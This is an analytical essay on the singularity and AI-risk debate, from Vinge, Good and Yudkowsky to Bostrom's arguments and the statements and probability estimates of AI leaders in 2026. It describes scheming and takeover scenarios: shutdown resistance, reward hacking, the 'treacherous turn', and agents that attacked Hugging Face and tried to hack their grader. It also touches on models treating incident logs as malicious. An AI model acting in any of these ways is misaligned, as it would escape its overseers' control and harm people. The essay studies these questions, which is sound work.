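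Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition, from a "soft takeoff", which would take years. He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, starting among large numbers of small connected computers, but he hoped for a soft one because it would be "ever so much safer". He especially feared a hard takeoff during an arms race in which two countries were each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and both took greater risks in the final hours.

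Hanson eventually gave up, saying "Uncle". He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his views on the speed of those changes. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given an argument, though he had not answered Hanson's objections to it.

### If the singularity doesn't happen

In the 1998 discussion, Vinge rated the Singularity not happening as the second most likely outcome. In 1993 he had described what the signs of this would be. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, and digital sound and pictures might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as Gunther Stent had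 predicted in a 1969 book.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed, half seriously, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then improve software only twice as much as a thousandfold one. He admitted that he had no way to measure how effective software was. But he would bet on failure if programmers went on specifying exactly what large systems did, and thought the singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. Today's large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing rule by rule, are much closer to the second approach.

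Vinge (2007) returned to the subject in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk he gave on 15 February 2007. The talk describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that no one can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails well before it reaches a physical limit. By 2040 in this scenario, nerds in old people's homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

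Vinge sketched three futures after that. In one, countries return to nuclear confrontation and destroy civilisation in a single afternoon. In another, population settles at a comfortable level, education spreads and people live long lives in peace. In the third, a "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this much more plausible than the peaceful future. He thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were the best hope for long-term survival.

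*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk it hosted by Vinge, reports that he still considered a singularity the most likely outcome. In his own notes, Vinge was more guarded, calling it the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. According to the summary, he also doubted that AI systems would exterminate people, because they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup. He answered "About four hours" when asked how long machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

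### Three meanings of one word

During the 1998 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a parody of the Bible in which everyone sees the singularity in terms of their own profession. The mathematician Vinge finds that the old models break down, Drexler finds complete control over matter, and the economist Hanson finds a revolution much like earlier ones. In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the confused ideas about the singularity into the three schools mentioned earlier, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

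He listed Ray Kurzweil under accelerating change, the school that extrapolates past trends, and Vinge under the event horizon. He illustrated the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue. To predict its moves, one would have to play as well as it did.

Good and Yudkowsky himself belonged to the intelligence explosion school. Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that its strong form requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each triggered only 0.9 on average, one initial improvement would lead to about ten in total, including the first, before the process died out.

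Vinge used all three ideas in his 1993 essay. He used the hardware curve to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, Good's loop to explain why change would then speed up, and the horizon to explain why he couldn't describe the result. The three ideas are consistent because he extended the curve only as far as the first superhuman mind.

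## The case that superhuman AI would probably or quite possibly end in catastrophe

Good and Vinge both mentioned that machines might end the human race, but neither explained in much detail why a machine would do it. Other writers worked out an explanation between about 2000 and 2014. The most influential of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible.

### From goal to warning

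Yudkowsky came across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he read one sentence about history reaching a point where "extrapolation breaks down" and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, a mailing list post from November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay containing an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

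Yudkowsky saw little danger at first because he thought intelligence leads to morality. He had built his own ethics by reasoning, so he supposed that a superintelligence would have "supermorality", as he later admitted in *My Childhood Death Spiral*. By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans haven't found it, but a superintelligence might. He told anyone who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity that it would do so only if that were the right thing to do. He later realized he had been assuming that whatever moves a mind to act must be what people mean by "right".

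In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, though he preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms), which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He also recommended being ready to evade any laws that restricted AI research.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also feared nanotechnology but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, Joy said he expected computers a million times more powerful by 2029. In an expanded version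 published in Wired the following April, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology "are threatening to make humans an endangered species".

Joy worried most that these technologies could copy themselves, so that the damage from one accident might multiply. That is a good reason to fear an engineered virus, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent machine would turn against its makers.

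The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in July 2000, planned to build a self-improving AI itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he explored how to design a benevolent one, but he still didn't feel that failure was a real possibility. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what would have happened if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had worried about rival projects building such an AI first. He now concluded that even the best project in the world could kill everyone if it wasn't good enough, and that people who don't know whether it is safe to continue should stop. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to describe its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues,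 *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

This history is ambiguous evidence about his judgement. He gave up a belief he had organised his life around, which few people manage. But he had held that belief very confidently, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. His argument has to be judged separately from his record.

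The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave part of that argument its clearest early statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change, unless their designers took care to prevent it. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off.

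The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into one argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them to a far larger audience. Much of the material was already familiar to people who had followed the debate, including William Gillis, who reviewed the book.

### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, for example, the program will use the same skill to get itself checkmated. A superintelligence could likewise have the goal of making paperclips, and understanding that people disapprove would not by itself give it a reason to stop.

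Some philosophers reject this thesis because they think a mind that truly understood moral facts would be moved by them. If so, the young Yudkowsky was roughly right. Even if these philosophers are wrong, the thesis shows only that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, not how often this would happen. Developers train their systems on human writing and then correct them, rather than picking goals at random.

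The next claim is that most goals give a system reasons to do some of the same things. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and it generalises Omohundro's point about the chess robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it briefly in *Human Compatible* (2019): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Money, computing power and raw materials are also useful for almost any goal, so a system could harm people without hating them. In a list of premises that Caplan (2016) published with his replies, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine devoted to paperclips doesn't hate you, "but you're made out of atoms that it can use".

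These reasons apply most strongly to a system that plans far ahead and has a goal with no upper limit. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another factory, while a machine told to make ten needs very little. Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest target might keep using resources to make sure it had counted correctly. That could happen only if the machine acts to reduce even tiny chances of error, which designers might be able to prevent.

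Developers can't simply give a system the goals they want, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent on the ratings that customers leave. The agent might end up with the goal of helping customers or the goal of getting high ratings, and during training it would behave the same way with either. But if it got a chance to edit the ratings, an agent whose goal was high ratings would have a reason to do so, unlike one whose goal was to help customers. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a harmless mistake of this kind, in which an agent went to a coin's old position after the coin had been moved.

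Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use an analogy with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection "trained" human ancestors to survive and reproduce, and a taste for sugar helped them do so. Their descendants invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the calories. The analogy shows that a training process can produce creatures with aims of their own. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because natural selection worked without foresight or any check on what creatures wanted, whereas developers can test a system and change its training.

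Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, worries more specifically about how developers now train agents by trial and error to maximise reward. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* argues that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. Penalties may not solve the problem, because a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

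The last claim is that people might not get a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, which is how aircraft became safe. But a system with bad goals that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in a weaker system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well. If the stronger one can defeat its overseers, they cannot retrain it.

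The economist Bryan Caplan accepts much of the argument. He agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice and that an unfriendly one would have reason to hide its aims. But on Econlib he rejected Yudkowsky's claim that AI might gain ability very rapidly, and thought that Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about it. If Caplan is right, early failures would probably be small enough to survive, and people would have time to learn from them. Slow progress would not remove the danger entirely, though. AI could still overtake its overseers over a period such as twenty years, and the warnings along the way would help only if somebody acted on them.

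### Default outcome or serious chance

Yudkowsky and Soares believe the argument shows that disaster is almost inevitable, and they mean the title of their book literally. Their claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, made the same assumption when he told TVW, a Washington State public affairs channel, that "with our current methods and our current understanding, it would go catastrophically wrong".

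IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) lists three supports for the book's claim. The first is that machine ability isn't capped at the human level. The second is that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals developers specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter. The third is that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they cannot inspect what a network is planning. Yudkowsky wants a complete stop to the training of superhuman systems. He could hold the same view and still expect humanity to survive if he thought governments would agree to a stop.

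Other prominent pessimists think there is a serious chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says that "we don't know what's going to happen". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, describes the present course as "playing Russian roulette with humanity". His comparison implies a grave risk but not a probable catastrophe, since a player usually survives a single round.

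The claim that catastrophe is probable is much harder to defend than the claim that it is quite possible. Suppose catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn, and each has a 95% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is about 81%. If each has a 60% chance, the total falls to about 13%. Someone who expects catastrophe by default must therefore be very confident of every premise, while someone who thinks it a serious possibility needs only to find none of them very unlikely. Merely casting doubt on one premise doesn't refute the weaker claim.

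Both views depend on machines becoming able to overpower people, and on intelligence being compatible with bad goals. They differ most over training. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that present methods fail almost every time and that developers cannot repair the failure in time. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, three lectures he gave in November, Christiano (2026) calls the available fixes "promising but partial". The risk would be serious even if these fixes only sometimes failed without anyone noticing.

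The weaker view also doesn't depend on the claim that almost every advanced system will resist control. Russell has argued that the problem is giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to let them switch it off, since a person reaching for the switch would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. Bengio worries most about systems that act in the world instead of just answering questions, which suggests that other kinds of system could be safer. If either is right, designers could avoid the danger, and the risk comes largely from the possibility that they won't.

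The weaker view also doesn't require everyone to die. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone lived, because it would end human self-determination.

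### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Within days his posts had more than 170 million views, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

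Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed and gave no probability in that sentence. He had trained models at the two companies for three years, but only four months of that was at Anthropic, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His complaint was about what competition would lead to, and he told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no obvious financial motive for exaggerating.

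Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought present chatbots posed a low extinction risk, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

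The next day the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he, too, put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports his answer that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. So Hinton was accepting a number the interviewer had offered. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that he also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. That article credits Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

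Also on 9 September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In a statement, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning was striking because he had for years been the best-known optimist among researchers who took the risk seriously. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) noted that he had long expected a gradual and manageable transition. In November he went further in his lectures and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

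| Person | Event | Probability | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on his colleagues' beliefs | AI kills everyone | None given ("could") | End of the decade | None stated |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | 10% "not unreasonable" | Ten years | None stated |
| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | 4%, rising to 15% | One year, then three | None; he allows for everything he expects |
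| Christiano, November | AI takeover | About 50% | None stated for this figure | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | About 33% | One year | Nobody slows down |

Only Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are directly comparable, because they concern the same event over the same period. Christiano's 15% is for a loss of control, which people could survive, so it doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger, even though it is higher than Hubinger's 10% and covers less time. The one-in-three figure is the probability that a dangerous machine will exist, and estimating the probability of catastrophe would also require estimating what that machine would do. Christiano's later figure of 50% applies only if developers move at a reckless pace, which he hopes they will avoid,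 so the rise from 15% doesn't show that he became much more pessimistic in two months.

Hinton's other figures are also easy to misread. He once gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* In October 2026 he told the Guardian that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10% to 20%, as DoNews reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. These figures could all reflect the same opinion, since a steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to 19% over two decades. But "catastrophic harm" may include disasters that most people survive, so he could equally have changed his mind.

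"Existential risk" causes similar confusion. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the term for any event that could destroy humanity's whole future potential, which could include permanent rule by machines. But IBTimes Australia treats the extinction figures, Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate of "civilizational catastrophe" as estimates of the same outcome.

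Nobody calculated any of these numbers from a tested model. Christiano describes his as a way of stating subjective beliefs, and Hinton has called such estimates gut feelings. Hinton told the Guardian he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a fair use of a rough number if the true risk is anywhere near it, but it does not help anyone decide between 5% and 20%.

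The short horizons also commit Hubinger and Christiano to predicting that superintelligence could come soon, and both rely on AI taking over AI research. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If automated research sped up progress only a little, Hubinger and Christiano would have good reason to lower their figures. Yudkowsky and Soares could leave their claim unchanged, because it is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whether in 2028 or 2128.

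## The case that superhuman AI is coming and can go well

Some people expect machines to overtake humanity and look forward to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. By 1999, as Kurzweil (2005) recounts in *The Singularity Is Near*, he was calling the robots of the 2040s humanity's "evolutionary heirs", which would learn human skills and share human goals. On this view, a future in which robots replaced humans might still be good. Most later optimists expect people to survive, and either to stay in charge or to become part of whatever takes over.

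The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge. His 2005 book helped popularise the word "singularity" (Fortune, 2026). In it, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps build the next. Any single method follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. When one method plateaus, another takes over, so the overall trend continues. He counted five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits.

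Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth because the growth rate was also growing. This could happen in a simple model where computers improve in proportion to what engineers know about building them, and engineers learn in proportion to the computing power they have. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, which becomes double exponential if spending on computers also grows exponentially.

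To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations the brain performs per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16. His fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11), where x is the number of centuries since 1900. For 2023 the exponent is about 16, so $1,000 would buy roughly as much computing as one brain does. By about 2049 it would buy as much as all human brains do together.

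Kurzweil admitted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, and he thought computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. Microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would then link neurons to computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed the same, so the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking. He regarded this merged mind as still human. People who declined to merge would find the new intelligences "transcendent servants", able to satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power.

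Kurzweil's dates are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than he thought, his curve reaches it only eight or nine years later. But a steady doubling every two years from his own figure for 2000 would put the $1,000 brain near 2046 instead of 2023. The dates therefore depend heavily on whether a new method always arrives when the old one runs out, and his evidence for that was only four earlier changeovers. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace integrated circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still make chips from silicon. The second exponential also needs spending on computers to keep growing exponentially, and that spending can't outgrow the whole economy for ever.

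His claims about progress in general are weaker. He wrote that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times that rate and so on do add up to about 20,000, but nobody has a unit for measuring the rate. His main evidence was a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. To show that he hadn't picked the milestones to suit himself, he combined fifteen lists from different sources. But modern people compiled all of them, and they know far more about the recent past. A scholar in 1500 might have drawn a similar chart, with the acceleration leading up to 1500.

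Developers also built today's AI without the detailed copy of the brain that Kurzweil expected them to need. They trained neural networks on human writing instead, which he had mentioned as a possibility. So even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how to get there.

None of this bears on whether the outcome will be good. Kurzweil is hopeful because he expects the machines to descend from human civilisation and respect their origins. But such machines could still have goals of their own, and merging with them may come too late to help. He expected the brain-linking robots to become practical only around 2030, and thought that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it". Machines could therefore be well ahead for years before many people had merged with them. Kurzweil himself wrote that the singularity would amplify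 people's destructive inclinations and that its full story "has not yet been written".

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman expects the singularity to feel much more ordinary than the rupture in human history that Kurzweil described. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (from Clark's 2025 repost). He argued that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). In his view, whole classes of jobs might disappear, but people would grow richer and get used to each change before the next.

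This is partly right, because an exponential curve never suddenly bends upward for someone living on it. But people don't adapt exponentially. A court case or an election takes about as many months as it did before, while AI changes more in each of those months.

Altman listed solving alignment as the first task, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, still thought Altman's essay was written to reassure readers when the default is "for everything to be not fine". A gentle pace would help people adjust to AI systems that do what they are told, but it would help much less if the systems didn't follow instructions.

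### Amodei and Hassabis: benefits on conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described the benefits he hopes AI will bring. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that he still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he also called for AI companies to slow down.

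Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

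He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed and promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Governments were less supportive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

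In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He noted some movement by governments, including a White House accord that recommended similar steps and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

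The policy rests on a disputed view of what a probability of disaster means. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that choices matter and still deny that anyone yet knows how to make the right technical ones. Amodei's optimism also depends on competitors making good choices, so the hostile response from governments matters a great deal to his case.

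Hassabis takes a similar position. In a July 2026 essay, he wrote that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity". He expected AGI within a few years, with perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and recommended "cautious optimism". The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes his main proposal, a US standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit their most advanced models, voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, deception and attempts to bypass safety measures.

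Nate Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. He welcomed the admission that "experts disagree" but was annoyed that Hassabis didn't mention that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Mowshowitz quotes both objections in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The first objection is a little unfair, since the new body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. But a 30-day review before release would do little about a model that caused trouble while its developers were still testing it.

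### Huang and Zuckerberg: the warnings are the problem

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, told CBS News after Coxon's resignation that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it can (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*). He regards safety as an engineering problem and says companies should never ship products before they are ready. He also prefers existing laws to new AI rules (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

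A promise not to ship unsafe products is sensible for chips, but AI agents can do harm before they are shipped. The agents in that summer's incidents, which came from several companies, were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations. Zero is also a very strong claim. Even if Huang thinks several steps in the pessimists' argument are weak, that doesn't entitle him to rule out its conclusion.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more developed case in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He found it surprising that the discourse from many AI developers was "so filled with doom", and he proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence and making a balance of power the foundation of safety. Sunnetci's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (2026) reports that he acknowledged AI systems might escape human control, and that his remedy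 is to keep several competing systems as checks on one another. But he told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk others raise, according to JawaPos' *Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). He also argued that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

Zuckerberg is right that a company or government with sole control of a superintelligence would be dangerous even if the machine obeyed it perfectly. He also favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the Hugging Face attack is a good example in his favour. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus treated its logs as potentially malicious, so the company used a downloadable Chinese model instead. Anthropic worries that attackers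 can download such models too.

However, a balance of power between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems act in their interests. If every company trains its models in much the same way, the models may share the same flaw, and several misaligned systems might find it easier to bargain with each other than with humans. Competition would then restrain individual systems without protecting people from AI systems as a group.

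### Technical grounds for optimism

Wiener feared that people would give a machine a purpose and leave out something important. Language models have made this less likely in one respect, because they learn usable concepts of harm, honesty and permission from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them a job. A household robot running on such a model wouldn't need a special rule against knocking over a child on the way to the coffee machine. Anthropic also trains its models on a written constitution, a set of values that the model "reads and keeps in mind" during training, as Amodei put it in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

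In that essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accused pessimists of tacitly assuming that an AI system must pursue a single narrow goal. A critic replied in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists had carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assumed it, and that a machine with complicated goals could still pursue them ruthlessly. Pessimists add that understanding a norm is different from caring about it. Con artists, who appear often in human writing, understand honesty very well but don't practice it.

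The optimists seem to have been right about models' understanding. Their motivation is harder to judge, especially because developers now follow training on text with extensive trial and error for reward. The more this later stage shapes a model's behaviour, the less reassuring it is that the model started by learning from text.

Another reason for optimism is that developers can learn from the systems they already have. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

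His comparison can also be used against him. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about a superintelligence by studying the models of 2026. Pessimists also expect a capable system to behave well until it can get away with misbehaving, in which case trial and error would correct only the faults it shows. Pacing helps with the first problem because smaller steps make each model more like the one before it. It doesn't remove the second, since some model will still be the first that could get away with misbehaving.

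AI may also help with safety research. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Pessimists reply that this runs into the same difficulty as Good's proviso, because people would have to trust the machine that advises them on how to control machines. AI that helps with safety research can also speed up the work that makes AI more powerful.

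How much trust is necessary depends on the task, though. An engineer can check whether a security hole reported by an AI system exists, but nobody has an equally simple test for a report that a new model is safe. AI help is therefore more reliable for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue on the DeepMind Institute's site that this gives people a chance to spot scheming and deception, but that developers must try to preserve that chance.

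### Who profits from which message

Huang said of the AI leaders who issue the warnings, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share offering before Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might be too powerful to control also advertises its power. According to the Financial Express, venture capitalists say that market leaders want a slowdown to preserve their lead. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September accuses the companies of breaking competition law by agreeing to one.

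Companies can also profit from reassuring the public about AI. Nvidia sells much of the hardware used for AI, so a slowdown would hurt its sales. Meta has fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, read Zuckerberg's plea for wide access as indirect criticism of both. Even a supporter of rapid growth, writing in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to sales pitches.

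Someone profits from each message, so a profit motive alone is poor evidence against either. What people did before they had money at stake, or against their own interests, is better evidence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* recalls that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement about extinction risk in 2023. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which makes it hard to believe that he invented the danger to sell shares.

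Zuckerberg is puzzled that someone as worried as Amodei would build the technology. Amodei answers that if careful companies abstained, authoritarian governments or less careful companies would build it anyway, and that a successful company can push its rivals towards better practices. He concedes that this works best when the company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The leading company also has the least to lose if everyone agrees to slow down together.

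## The case that the explosion or the catastrophe is doubtful

Sceptics' main argument used to be that machines would never be clever enough to worry about, which is now very hard to defend. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both were Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest known in mathematics. Even ACS's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, which makes light of most doomsday scenarios, admits that the Navier–Stokes result might leave readers less optimistic.

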